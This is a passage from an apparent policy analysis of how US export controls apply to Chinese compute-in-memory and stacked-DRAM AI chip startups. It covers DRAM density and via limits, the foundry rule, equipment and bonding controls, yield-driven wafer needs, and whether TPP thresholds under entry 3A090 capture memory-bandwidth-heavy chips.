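Only Witinmem's flash arrays clearly use unrestricted processes. The controls cover the DF1000, although Wei is right that his approach doesn't need the most advanced process, since 14 nm is several generations old. To fall outside the definition, Dongfang Suanxin would have to return to planar transistors at 22 or 28 nm, which would fit roughly half as many transistors into the same area.

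### Stacking can turn ordinary DRAM into restricted DRAM

BIS calculates the density of stacked DRAM by dividing the stack's total capacity by its footprint, so each added layer raises the density. Alibaba's 2022 design stored 0.064 gigabits per square millimetre in one layer, well below the limit. Three such layers would reach 0.19 gigabits per square millimetre, still below the limit, but a fourth would exceed it at 0.26.

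When a stack sits inside a package, the rule uses the area of the package, which may help the manufacturer. Four of Alibaba's layers in a package with twice the stack's footprint would count as 0.13 gigabits per square millimetre, below the limit again. It isn't obvious from the text whether the stack's area or the package's applies to bonded wafers that leave one plant to be packaged at another.

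The limit on vias is harder to avoid. A single DRAM layer can exchange data with the logic through the copper contacts between them, but a second layer must send its data through vias in the first layer's silicon. In the earlier example, the DF1000 needed 51,200 data lines, each running at 1 gigabit per second. If the chip has four stacks of two DRAM layers each, and the upper layers carry half the data, each lower die needs about 6,400 vias for data alone. Faster lines would reduce that number but use more power.

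The DRAM in a DF1000 could be unrestricted if it is a single layer made on an older process. But 快科技 described a three-layer structure, which suggests two layers of DRAM, so the via limit may apply.

### What a Chinese factory may still import

The controls restrict what suppliers can sell to Chinese chip factories. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a seller to get a licence for any item under US jurisdiction that it knows will help develop or produce chips at a Chinese facility that makes advanced-node chips. This covers valves and cleaning chemicals as well as etching machines. BIS generally presumes that it will refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories.

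A seller that doesn't know which node the factory makes still needs a licence for chipmaking machines, materials, software and technology. Another clause covers American design software when the seller knows a customer will use it to design an advanced-node chip for production in China. This clause applies whether or not the customer is on the Entity List, so it covers a 14 nm chip like the DF1000 as well as anything Huawei designs. Dongfang Suanxin describes an all-Chinese supply chain from wafer production onward but doesn't say which design software its engineers used.

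Washington can't take back the machines already in Chinese factories, and Chinese companies have bought a great many. Rhodium Group found that the average price of lithography systems imported into China rose by more than 200 per cent between early 2022 and early 2024, while the global average price of comparable ASML machines rose by about 20 per cent. It concludes that Chinese buyers had shifted to more advanced models. According to CSIS, the country-wide limit still doesn't cover some of the older machines for immersion lithography, which factories use at 14 nm.

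Access to new machines is the main constraint on growth, but keeping old ones productive depends mainly on parts and service. A lithography or etching machine needs regular replacement parts and adjustment, often by the supplier's own engineers. Rhodium describes the American strategy as a bet that Chinese yields will fall to critically low levels without this help. Chinese factories can slow the decline by stockpiling parts, taking them from idle machines or training their own engineers. Domestic suppliers can replace some parts, but Ye and colleagues found that Chinese equipment makers are still weak in advanced processes.

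The exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands also leave gaps in the restrictions on parts. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would close some of them. It would press both governments to align their rules with US rules and let the United States act alone if they refused. According to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), the bill could stop sales of ASML's immersion machines to China, as well as the supply of parts and service for machines already delivered. ASML, which expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China, argues that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese equipment.

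The bill was not law when TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) reviewed it in July. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). But the equipment law may be delayed until next year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). This bill matters more to the startups than most chip-export rules because a 14 nm line that can't get parts would eventually produce fewer working chips, however good the startups' designs were.

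### The foundry rule

A Chinese designer can avoid the problems of Chinese factories by using TSMC or Samsung, but since January 2025 it has had to satisfy the foundry rule. BIS wrote the rule because designers could understate a chip's performance, sometimes through shell companies, and foundries had no reliable way to check. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits on AI processors.

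The rule starts from two things that a foundry or packaging company can verify: the process node and the number of transistors. If a logic chip is made at 16/14 nm or below, or has non-planar transistors, the foundry must presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip. In its original form, the rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. The designer is on BIS's approved list or meets the conditions for an "authorised" designer.
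2. The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list confirms the same.

For a package without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Chinese startups can't use the first route because BIS excludes any designer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Their subsidiaries in Taiwan or Singapore don't qualify either. Designers from Taiwan and allied countries could qualify as authorised by agreeing to report their orders, and BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to apply for full approval.

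The other two routes left Chinese designers considerable room. Nvidia's 12 nm V100 has about 21 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, or 26 million per square millimetre. At that density, a full-size die of 800 square millimetres also has about 21 billion, well below the limit, while two have 42 billion. The official count would be somewhat higher, because BIS multiplies the die's area by the density the process can achieve, regardless of how many transistors the designer used. DRAM and 28 nm flash dies don't count towards the total.

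TSMC could therefore have made a small Chinese AI chip, such as one for a laptop, without a licence if the chip's real performance also stayed below the separate limits on AI processors. A DF1000 with several logic dies would have failed the transistor test, so Dongfang Suanxin has a strong reason to use a Chinese foundry, while Houmo may have had a choice.

The November 2026 rule reduced that choice for designers in China and other places where advanced AI chips require a licence. ETNews (2026), a South Korean trade newspaper, describes the change as closing a "fast track" through approved packaging companies and expects it to hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

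Witinmem is an example of a company the foundry rule might affect. GlobalFoundries makes the 12 nm logic die of its WTM-8, a chip that draws under 2 watts and must have far fewer than 30 billion transistors. GlobalFoundries is also on BIS's list of approved packaging companies, so it could previously have confirmed the count itself. But Witinmem is headquartered in Beijing, and the chip may now need a licence even though nobody would use it in a data centre. The rule doesn't cover Witinmem's older 40 nm chip, the WTM2101.

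### Who is on the Entity List

None of the startups seems to be on the Entity List, though the evidence is indirect. Rhodium's account of the 140 companies added in December 2024 doesn't name any of them. GlobalFoundries announced its work with Witinmem in October 2024, which would be odd if Witinmem had been listed. BIS has listed Chinese AI chip designers before, including 13 companies in October 2023, and can add others at short notice. A startup that sells data-centre chips successfully becomes a more likely target.

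The startups' potential suppliers are much more exposed to the controls. Several subsidiaries of SMIC, China's leading foundry, are on the list, as is Wuhan Xinxin (XMC), a Yangtze Memory subsidiary that bonds wafers and develops high-bandwidth memory. XMC and some of the SMIC subsidiaries are also among the sixteen companies under wider restrictions that apply to foreign suppliers too.

CXMT's absence from the list protects it less than it appears to, because in January 2025 BIS extended those wider restrictions to any facility in China that makes advanced-node logic or DRAM, whether or not its owner is listed. The same revision added DRAM factories that the December definition had missed. Any CXMT plant that makes 18 nm-class DRAM should fall under the rule. CXMT has still bought many foreign machines, probably because of the exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands and because the controls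 depend on what a seller knows about the factory.

If the suspended rule on subsidiaries of listed companies returns in January 2027, suppliers would also have to check who owns a factory that isn't itself listed. That would matter most for new plants that SMIC or Yangtze Memory set up under other names.

### Who could make the wafers

A stacked chip needs a logic factory, a DRAM factory and a plant that can bond their wafers. Dongfang Suanxin hasn't named any of the three, but China has few candidates.

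SMIC is the obvious candidate to make the 14 nm logic. Its spare capacity is hard to estimate because it doesn't publish its output at that node. Huawei also has a strong claim on that capacity, because its 7 nm chips use many of the same machines. CSIS quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which writes that most 7 nm tools could plausibly also serve a 28 nm line, so the overlap at 14 nm should be even larger. When SMIC can't freely import more machines, it has to choose between making 14 nm chips for a startup and 7 nm chips for Huawei, which Epoch AI estimates will produce 1.5 million AI processors this year.

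The startups could get DRAM from CXMT or from a design company such as UniIC (the UNIC whose die TechInsights found in the Jasminer mining machine). UniIC has experience with bonded DRAM but depends on other companies' factories. SwaySure in Shenzhen also makes DRAM, but Rhodium places it in Huawei's network of partner factories, where Huawei's projects are likely to get priority.

The worldwide DRAM shortage in 2026 makes this a bad time to be a new customer. Memory makers have shifted production to HBM and AI servers. A Chinese manufacturer can sell almost any ordinary DRAM it makes at a high price, or develop HBM for Huawei with the state's encouragement. The HBM that Grunewald and Akula expect from Chinese factories this year would also use a good deal of DRAM capacity. A startup that wants a custom DRAM wafer, with an unusual layout and no other buyers, would probably have to pay in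 advance. The shortage also affects Houmo's M50, which can need up to 48 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM per chip, but not Witinmem's speech chips, which need none.

China looks strongest in bonding. Yangtze Memory has made flash for years by joining a wafer of memory cells to a wafer of control circuits, and XMC offers wafer bonding to other companies. Their experience doesn't transfer completely to AI processors, whose logic dies are larger and hotter than flash dies and need contacts across their whole face.

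### Controls on bonding machines

CSIS reports that the country-wide restriction on equipment for through-silicon vias covers only advanced machines for HBM, and that BIS tried to avoid restricting equipment sales for older chips. The December 2024 controls also left a gap for hybrid bonding equipment, as Grunewald and Akula noted, so a Chinese plant that only bonds wafers may be able to import its machines. Some leading suppliers, such as EV Group of Austria, are outside the United States.

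Which controls apply can depend on the buyer's status. XMC is subject to the restrictions on listed companies, which cover much more equipment than the country-wide list does. A bonding line inside an advanced-node factory comes under the rule covering "any item".

For a separate plant, much depends on an exclusion in BIS's end-use rule, under which "production" doesn't include assembly, test or packaging steps that leave the chip's technology level unchanged. Bonding one finished DRAM wafer to one finished logic wafer could qualify as such a step. Bonding four DRAM wafers together might not, because the stack could exceed the density limit even if no single layer does. This looks like the kind of doubtful case in which BIS invites companies to ask for an advisory opinion.

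Bonding equipment is therefore less restricted than the machines for 14 nm logic, but BIS could close the gap with a single amendment. Chinese companies have a strong reason to buy bonding machines before that happens, as they bought HBM before it was restricted.

### How yield multiplies the wafers needed

To see how much the lower yield that Wei concedes could matter for volume, suppose 90 per cent of the logic dies work, 90 per cent of the DRAM dies work and 95 per cent of the bonds succeed. These numbers are illustrative, since no Chinese company has published its own. When a factory joins whole wafers, the share of working stacks is:

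0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.77

Each further layer of DRAM multiplies the result by 0.855 (0.90 × 0.95), so two layers give 66 per cent and four give 48 per cent.

The next table applies these yields to an order for 100,000 accelerators. It assumes four 800-square-millimetre logic dies per accelerator, 64 logic dies per wafer, and DRAM with the density of Alibaba's 2022 design.

| DRAM layers | Working stacks | Memory per accelerator | Logic wafers | DRAM wafers |
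|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 26 GB | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| 2 | 66% | 51 GB | 9,500 | 19,000 |
| 4 | 48% | 102 GB | 13,000 | 52,000 |
| 6 | 35% | 154 GB | 17,800 | 107,000 |

Going from one layer to four quadruples the memory but takes more than six times as many DRAM wafers and 60 per cent more logic wafers.

Making 100,000 accelerators with two layers each would take about 800 logic wafers and 1,600 DRAM wafers a month. The DRAM order would be modest for a large manufacturer, even in a shortage. A million accelerators with four layers each would take 43,000 DRAM wafers a month, enough to occupy a sizeable factory. On paper, those million accelerators would have about 60 per cent of the combined computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 production.

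Denser DRAM would help more than anything else. At 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, the most that the rule's density test allows, a layer on a full-size die holds 20 gigabytes. Four stacks with one such layer each would give an accelerator 80 gigabytes and need 8,100 DRAM wafers per 100,000 units. The DRAM limits therefore matter a great deal to these chips, because the startups need more wafers and layers if the DRAM stays below the limits, and their supplier has trouble importing equipment if it exceeds them.

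The assumed 90 per cent yield may be optimistic for DRAM. An ordinary DRAM die is small, perhaps a twelfth of a full-size logic die. If 98 per cent of these small dies work, the chance that twelve adjacent dies all work is 0.98¹², or 78 per cent. To reach 90 per cent over the whole area, each twelfth would need a yield of about 99.1 per cent. Designers can reach this yield by adding spare rows and banks and switching off the faulty ones, which gives up some capacity.

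They can also cut up the DRAM wafers, test the dies and bond only the good ones. If the dies on both sides were tested, only bonding failures would ruin a stack, so 81 per cent of four-layer stacks would work instead of 48 per cent. The 100,000 accelerators would then need about 8,500 logic wafers instead of 13,000, and 34,000 DRAM wafers instead of 52,000. But placing dies one at a time is slower, and dust from cutting can spoil the fine copper contacts. Suanmiao says it bonds whole wafers, so it will need high yields from both suppliers.

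### What shipment figures would reveal

Dongfang Suanxin's announced deliveries are too small to show whether it can manufacture in volume. With two layers of DRAM and the yields above, the 128 cards its first customer already uses would need about 12 logic wafers. Factories usually process wafers in lots of 25, so a single lot could have supplied all of them. The cluster of about 1,000 cards due by the end of 2026 would need roughly 95 logic wafers and 190 DRAM wafers. A company could make that many in a pilot run, with engineers closely overseeing each lot, and outsiders wouldn't notice if yields were poor.

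Shipping ten thousand cards a quarter for a year would be much better evidence. To do that, the company would need a regular place in a 14 nm factory's schedule and a steady supply of DRAM, and the factories would have to keep their machines working without unrestricted access to parts. The price would also be useful evidence, since a company with low yields can still ship large numbers for a while if its investors cover the losses. Stable prices and repeat orders from customers who aren't shareholders would suggest the yields are tolerable.

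Shipment figures alone wouldn't show where the wafers came from. Huawei built many of its processors with HBM that it had stockpiled, and a startup could do the same with foreign DRAM or logic dies. Engineers who tore down a DF1000 could identify the logic process, count the DRAM layers and vias, and measure whether the memory cells are above or below 0.0026 square micrometres. The claim of a domestic supply chain would be much stronger if a chip bought in 2027 and another bought a year later both contained recently made Chinese dies.

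## Do the rules' performance measures capture these chips?

A foreign chip with the DF1000's announced speed would need a US licence for sale to China. One like Houmo's M50 probably would not, and Witinmem's chips are far below every limit. These results depend on how the rules measure arithmetic performance, which often isn't a good guide to how useful a chip is for AI if it is built around memory bandwidth.

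When Dongfang Suanxin sells a Chinese-made DF1000 to a Chinese customer, there is no export to license. The performance measures matter when a foreign company wants to sell a similar chip to China, or when a foreign foundry makes a Chinese design and ships it back. They can also matter to buyers elsewhere, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Chinese chips above the limits for AI processors could break US rules. Its reason was that the makers had probably used US technology without the necessary licence. BIS named three of Huawei's Ascend chips, but using a DF1000 in a Malaysian data centre could carry the same risk.

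### The wording of entry 3A090

AI processors come under entry 3A090 of the US control list. The version in the Federal Register (2025) of 16 January 2025 covers "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" that reach certain limits. A note to the entry lists graphics processors, neural processors and "in-memory processors" among the examples. A designer therefore can't argue that CIM as such is outside the entry, but could argue that the word "digital" excludes arrays that compute with analogue currents.

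The limits combine two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. This counts as two operations on datasheets, so the formula multiplies by 2. In practice, TPP is the advertised speed in TOPS or TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest value among them.

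| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density (per mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip's TPP from depending on the number format. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800 either way. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 6.04, just above the 5.92 limit.

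The density test makes it harder to avoid the 4,800 TPP limit by splitting a large chip into smaller ones. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 8,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres. A company could divide it into four chips with a TPP of 2,000 each and sell them as a set. Each would be below 4,800, but its density would still be 10, so paragraph a.2 would cover it. If the company made six chips instead, the entry would not cover them, because each would have a TPP of about 1,333, below the 1,600 minimum. That minimum also excludes phone processors and other small chips, however dense they are. Paragraph b covers designs that are somewhat slower or less dense than the A100.

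The original entry from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) covered only chips that also exchanged at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia got around it by selling Chinese customers versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. BIS then replaced the criteria with the current, simpler ones, which are based on TPP and density (Federal Register, 2023).

There is also an exemption for chips that suppliers neither design nor market for data centres, as long as their TPP is below 4,800.

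### The DF1000 is over the line

At 520 TFLOPS in a 16-bit format, the DF1000 has a TPP of 520 × 16 = 8,320. This is well above the 4,800 threshold, so the rules capture the chip regardless of its die area or intended use. A faster 8-bit mode could raise its TPP but not lower it.

The rule uses the speed for ordinary, "dense" matrices, but some companies advertise a doubled speed that applies only when half the weights are zero. If the 520 TFLOPS were such a figure, the TPP would be 4,160, and whether the entry covers the chip would depend on its performance density. With four logic dies of 800 square millimetres each, the density would be 1.3, and the chip would fall outside the entry altogether. Nothing in the launch material suggests that Dongfang Suanxin used the doubled figure, but the company hasn't published enough to rule it out.

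The number of packages also matters because TPP applies to each integrated circuit, not to the whole card. If a DF1000 card carried two separately packaged chips, each would have a TPP of 4,160. With two full-size logic dies in each package, the density would be 2.6, and paragraph b.1 would still cover both chips.

### The M50 and the meaning of "16-bit"

The M50's 160 TOPS at 8 bits give it a TPP of 1,280, which is below every limit. But Houmo also advertises 100 trillion operations a second in a format it calls bFP16. If that counts as 16 bits, the TPP is 1,600, the threshold at which density begins to matter.

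The name may refer to a block floating-point format, in which a group of numbers shares one exponent, which sets their scale, instead of each number having its own. For example, 96, 40 and 24 become 12, 5 and 3 with a shared factor of 8. The chip multiplies the small integers and applies the shared factor once for the whole group, which takes much less circuitry than handling a separate exponent for each number.

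The rule defines bit length as "the largest bit-length of the inputs to the multiply operation". In a block format with 8-bit integers, only those 8 bits enter each multiplier, so the M50's TPP in bFP16 would be 800, and the higher 8-bit figure of 1,280 would count. Counting the 8-bit shared exponent in full for every number would raise the bit length to 16 and the bFP16 TPP to 1,600. Dividing the exponent's bits among a group of eight numbers would give a bit length of 9 and a TPP of 900.

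If bFP16 numbers share an exponent, counting only the integer's bits best fits the rule's wording, because the shared exponent isn't an input to each multiplication. But if bFP16 is an ordinary 16-bit format, with an exponent for each number, the bit length is 16. Houmo would have to publish the layout to settle this. Until then, the name makes 16 the safer assumption for an exporter.

With a TPP of 1,600, whether the M50 is covered depends on its counted die area. Paragraph a.2 would cover an M50 with a counted area of up to about 270 square millimetres, and paragraph b.2 would cover one of up to 500. A larger die would fall outside both. Houmo claims that its computing core is 70 per cent smaller than a conventional one, which would make the chip more likely to be covered, because a smaller die raises the performance density.

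None of this matters when the M50 is used in a laptop, because the rules exempt chips not meant for data centres. But Houmo also sells the M50 on cards for small servers, and a foreign company that marketed such a card to data centres could lose the exemption. The four chips on Houmo's largest card would have a combined TPP of 6,400, but they would count as four separate circuits if each has its own package.

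### Arrays made on planar processes

The area in the density formula includes only "logic dies manufactured with a process node that uses a non-planar transistor architecture". DRAM dies don't count, and neither do logic dies made on planar processes such as 28 or 40 nm.

In a mixed package, excluding the area of the planar dies raises the performance density, so a designer can't lower it by adding cheap planar silicon. In Witinmem's WTM-8, for example, only the area of the 12 nm logic die would count, not that of the 28 nm flash die.

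If every die is planar, the counted area is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The entry has no instruction for this case. The more reasonable reading is that a purely planar chip has no performance density and only the TPP limit of 4,800 applies to it. The other reading is that density becomes infinite as the area approaches zero, so any planar chip with a TPP of 1,600 is covered. That makes little sense, because it would treat the oldest processes as the densest.

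On that reading, a planar chip can have three times the TPP of a very dense FinFET chip before it needs a licence. This does not affect Witinmem's current products. The WTM2101 has a TPP of 0.4 (0.05 TOPS × 8 bits), and the WTM-8 has a TPP of about 288 (24 TOPS × 12 bits).

A larger planar CIM chip could come much closer to the limit. TSMC's 22 nm SRAM array achieved 16.3 TOPS per square millimetre. If that figure is for 4-bit numbers, each square millimetre adds about 65 to the TPP, and arrays covering 74 square millimetres would reach 4,800. A complete chip would need much more area, but it would not need an advanced process.

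A planar chip with DRAM bonded to it and a total processing performance just below 4,800 would be more troubling. It could reach almost 300 TFLOPS at 16 bits, twice the H20's speed, with bandwidth like the DF1000's. It would also avoid the foundry presumption, so a Chinese designer might be able to have it made abroad. Power would be a serious obstacle. At the efficiency of Nvidia's 12 nm V100, 300 TFLOPS would take more than 700 watts, and 28 nm logic would take even more unless CIM achieved much of its expected power savings.

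### Counting operations in an analogue array

The formula can still be applied to an analogue array, even though the array has no separate multipliers to count. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition for every complete result. An array with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a weight at every crossing therefore performs a million multiply-accumulate operations per result. If each result takes one microsecond, the array performs a trillion of these operations a second, or 1 MacTOPS. At 8 bits, its TPP is 2 × 1 × 8 = 16.

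The time counted for a multiplication has to cover every step needed to finish it, including conversion. Many arrays feed in an 8-bit input one bit at a time, so counting each of the eight steps as a full 8-bit operation would overstate the speed eightfold. If eight output wires share one converter and conversion takes most of the time, the array runs at about an eighth of the speed it would reach with a converter on every wire. A pair of cells that represents one positive or negative weight should count once.

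Bit length is harder to define because a voltage has no bits. The sensible choice is the resolution of the digital inputs or the stored weights, whichever is larger. This may overstate the chip's precision, since electrical noise can leave a nominal 8-bit array with fewer useful bits, but the rule measures theoretical peak performance. BIS's 2022 entry didn't require a bit length for analogue units because it multiplied their speed by a flat 8. The 2023 revision removed that provision.

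A lawyer could argue from its removal that only the digital part of a mixed chip counts towards the limits, since the present entry covers circuits with "digital processing units". But the technical note adds up the TPP of "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without the word "digital", and the examples include in-memory processors. Most analogue AI chips also contain some digital processors. An exporter would be unwise to leave the analogue arrays out of the calculation without first asking BIS.

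The question would become pressing if Witinmem built the 500 to 2,000 TOPS cloud chips on its old roadmap. At 8 bits, a chip reaches the 4,800 threshold at 600 TOPS.

### Does bonded DRAM count as HBM?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because it is important for advanced computing. Paragraph 3A090.c covers DRAM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard. An HBM3 stack delivers about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre.

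The DF1000's DRAM would exceed the limit of 2 if its stacks covered less than 3,200 square millimetres in total (6,400 ÷ 3,200 = 2), which is the area of four full-size dies. Two stacks, each with the area of a full-size die, would give a result of 4, and one would give 8. Spreading the same bandwidth over more silicon lowers the result. A larger package also lowers it when a stack sits inside one, because the rule then uses the package's area.

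The rules, though, exempt memory packaged with a logic chip "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". Without this exemption, every Nvidia accelerator would count as memory as well as a processor. The text doesn't mention hybrid bonding, but a finished DF1000 is clearly a processor, so the exemption should apply. The chip would then need a licence because of its TPP, not its memory.

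DRAM that hasn't yet been joined to a processor gets no such exemption. If Dongfang Suanxin bought custom DRAM wafers abroad and bonded them in China, the supplier would have to check the wafers against the bandwidth limit. The entry also covers HBM attached to a logic die that serves as its control interface, so adding a simple controller to the memory wouldn't qualify it for the exemption.

There is a gap between the limits on processors and the limit on memory. A foreign chip with 99 TFLOPS at 16 bits, the DF1000's bandwidth and enough memory for a 70-billion-parameter model would have a TPP of 1,584, just under the lowest limit for processors. If BIS accepted that the chip's main function was processing, the HBM limit wouldn't apply either. The chip could decode as fast as a DF1000 for a single user. With 16-bit weights, its arithmetic would become the bottleneck at about 15 users, and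 it would process prompts slowly. But it would be very useful for decoding alongside a faster processor. BIS could argue that a chip with so little arithmetic and so much bandwidth is mainly memory, though the rule gives no test for deciding which function is dominant.

### The licence-review limits of January 2026

Since January 2026, US officials have also used memory bandwidth to decide how to review licence applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The chips still need a licence.

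| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| DF1000 | 8,320 | 6,400 | Yes |
| DF2000 (planned) | 16,000 | 15,000 | No |
| DF3000 (planned) | 32,000 | 20,000 | No |

For stacked chips, the bandwidth limit is stricter than the TPP limit. The DF1000's TPP is less than half the maximum, but its bandwidth is only 100 gigabytes a second below the limit. The DF2000 would be well under the TPP limit but have more than twice the permitted bandwidth.

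BIS defined total DRAM bandwidth broadly enough to include bonded memory. It covers every connection between the processor and DRAM, inside or outside the package, unless the exporter has already counted it as bandwidth to other chips. The measure covers only DRAM, so the 150 terabytes a second that Nvidia's LPU reads from SRAM would count as zero, as would reads inside Houmo's SRAM arrays or Witinmem's flash.

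To qualify, a chip that meets the two limits must also be exported from the United States and have already been on sale there when the rule came out. Exporters must certify that the sales won't delay American orders, and an American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. Sales to China and Macau can't exceed half of the product's US sales, measured by total TPP. A Chinese-designed chip shipped to China from a Taiwanese foundry would still face a presumption of denial, as would a foreign copy of the DF1000 launched after January.

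### What has changed since

In mid-2026, BIS issued guidance on the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms. Lawyers saw the guidance more as a clarification than as a new restriction, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026). A correction in February 2025 had changed 3A090's table of licence requirements but not its performance limits (Federal Register, 2025).

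The November 2026 rule on remote access made TPP more important. According to Morrison Foerster, its licence requirement applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 758 H200s. Neither Morrison Foerster's list of main changes nor the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary includes a new limit for individual chips, so the thresholds in 3A090 appear unchanged.

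A total based on TPP has the same weakness as a limit on a single chip, because TPP doesn't measure memory bandwidth. A data centre could reach 12 million TPP with about 1,440 chips like the DF1000, which would have a combined memory bandwidth of 9.2 petabytes a second. The 758 H200s needed to reach the same total would have 3.6 petabytes a second. Chips below the limits in 3A090 wouldn't count toward the total.

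### How well TPP tracks usefulness

Nvidia's H20 is the clearest example of the problem. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 limit, and its performance density of about 2.9 is under the 3.2 limit.

| Chip | TPP compared with H200 | Decode speed for one user compared with H200 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 15% | 83% |
| Ascend 950DT | about 50% | 83% |
| DF1000 | 53% | 133% |

The decode speeds are upper limits calculated from rated bandwidth, and they assume the model fits in each chip's memory. TPP greatly understates the decode performance of all three chips. It is more accurate when processing prompts takes up much of the time. In the earlier estimates for a 70-billion-parameter model, the H20 could handle 29 per cent as many requests as the H200 when prompts were long, and 43 per cent as many when prompts were short and answers long. Based on TPP alone, the figure would be 15 per cent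 in both cases.

For SRAM CIM chips, by contrast, TPP overstates performance on work limited by memory bandwidth, such as decode. The M50's TPP could be as high as 1,600, two thirds of the H20's, but the H20 reads its memory 26 times as fast. TPP remains a good guide to performance on prefill and most training.

### The case for measuring bandwidth

In April 2025, according to Nvidia's filing to investors, the US government told the company that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government had in effect accepted that TPP missed something important, but it corrected the omission with a letter to one company, so a startup in California or Seoul designing a decode chip can't tell from the published limits in 3A090 what its obligations are.

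A public threshold would be fairer to exporters and harder to design around. BIS already has a workable definition of total DRAM bandwidth, and applicants under the January policy must report that bandwidth and the memory capacity inside the package. A bandwidth limit of 4,000 gigabytes a second, with a low minimum TPP, would cover the H20 and any foreign equivalent of the DF1000, but not the M50 or today's gaming cards.

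The argument has become stronger as decode has taken up more of AI companies' work, including reinforcement learning. A control that permits fast decode chips therefore allows some of the work it was meant to restrict, including some training.

The case for energy efficiency is weaker. Electricity and cooling limit how many chips a data centre can run, so a chip that does the same work with half the power can double the site's output. The claims for CIM and stacking are largely about this advantage, which TPP doesn't measure. BIS already collects the necessary figures, because it asks applicants for each chip's power consumption at its maximum TPP.

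But a limit on efficiency alone would catch laptop chips long before the accelerators that BIS worries about. At a TPP of 1,600 and 10 watts, the M50 scores 160 per watt, about seven times as much as the H200. The score also depends on the clock speed and voltage the manufacturer sets. With both 20 per cent lower, the same silicon could score more than 50 per cent higher. An exporter could easily lower the score by raising the clock speed, and the customer could reduce the speed again after delivery.

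### Objections to a bandwidth limit

A wider definition would include more ordinary products. If on-chip SRAM counted, a 16-core laptop processor could exceed 4,000 gigabytes a second from its caches alone. At 5 gigahertz, a core that reads 64 bytes per cycle reaches 320 gigabytes a second, and 16 cores reach 5,120. Limiting the measure to DRAM solves that problem but leaves out SRAM-based processors such as the LPU. BIS could count SRAM only above a certain capacity, though designers could then keep their chips below that threshold too.

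Consumer chips would also eventually exceed a fixed bandwidth limit. Nvidia's leading gaming card had a memory bandwidth of 1,008 gigabytes a second in 2022 and 1,792 in 2025. At that rate of growth, the card two generations later would exceed 4,000. An exemption for products not meant for data centres would help, as it does in the present rule, but companies can put gaming cards in servers. A bandwidth limit would also need a minimum TPP, because some network chips use HBM to hold data in transit.

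Bandwidth is also not very informative without capacity. Adding capacity to the test would make it more accurate but also more complicated, and would give companies more combinations to exploit.

Where Chinese startups are concerned, the most serious objection to adding a new threshold to 3A090 is that it would hardly affect them. It would keep some foreign decode chips out of China and perhaps stop some Chinese designs from using foreign foundries. The DF1000 already exceeds the TPP limit, yet Dongfang Suanxin can still sell it in China. Tighter limits on imports could even help the company by removing foreign competitors from the market it hopes to win.

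### Relying on manufacturing controls instead

Manufacturing controls work regardless of a chip's design. A factory needs etching machines, spare parts and a good yield to make 14 nm logic, whether it goes into a conventional accelerator, a reconfigurable one or an SRAM array. A designer can cut TPP or enlarge a die to satisfy 3A090, but neither change reduces the equipment the factory needs. Advanced machines also have far fewer suppliers than chips do, so officials have fewer transactions to watch.

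But these controls are weakest on planar logic, simpler forms of DRAM and bonding, which is where CIM and stacked memory are most distinctive. If companies learn to get good performance from these technologies, controls aimed at the newest processes will not cover their chips.

BIS could reasonably use both instruments for different purposes. A published limit on DRAM bandwidth would cover imported decode chips, which manufacturing controls can't reach. Restricting hybrid bonding machines would be a better way to slow China's production of stacked chips, but BIS would need Austria's cooperation to stop sales by EV Group.
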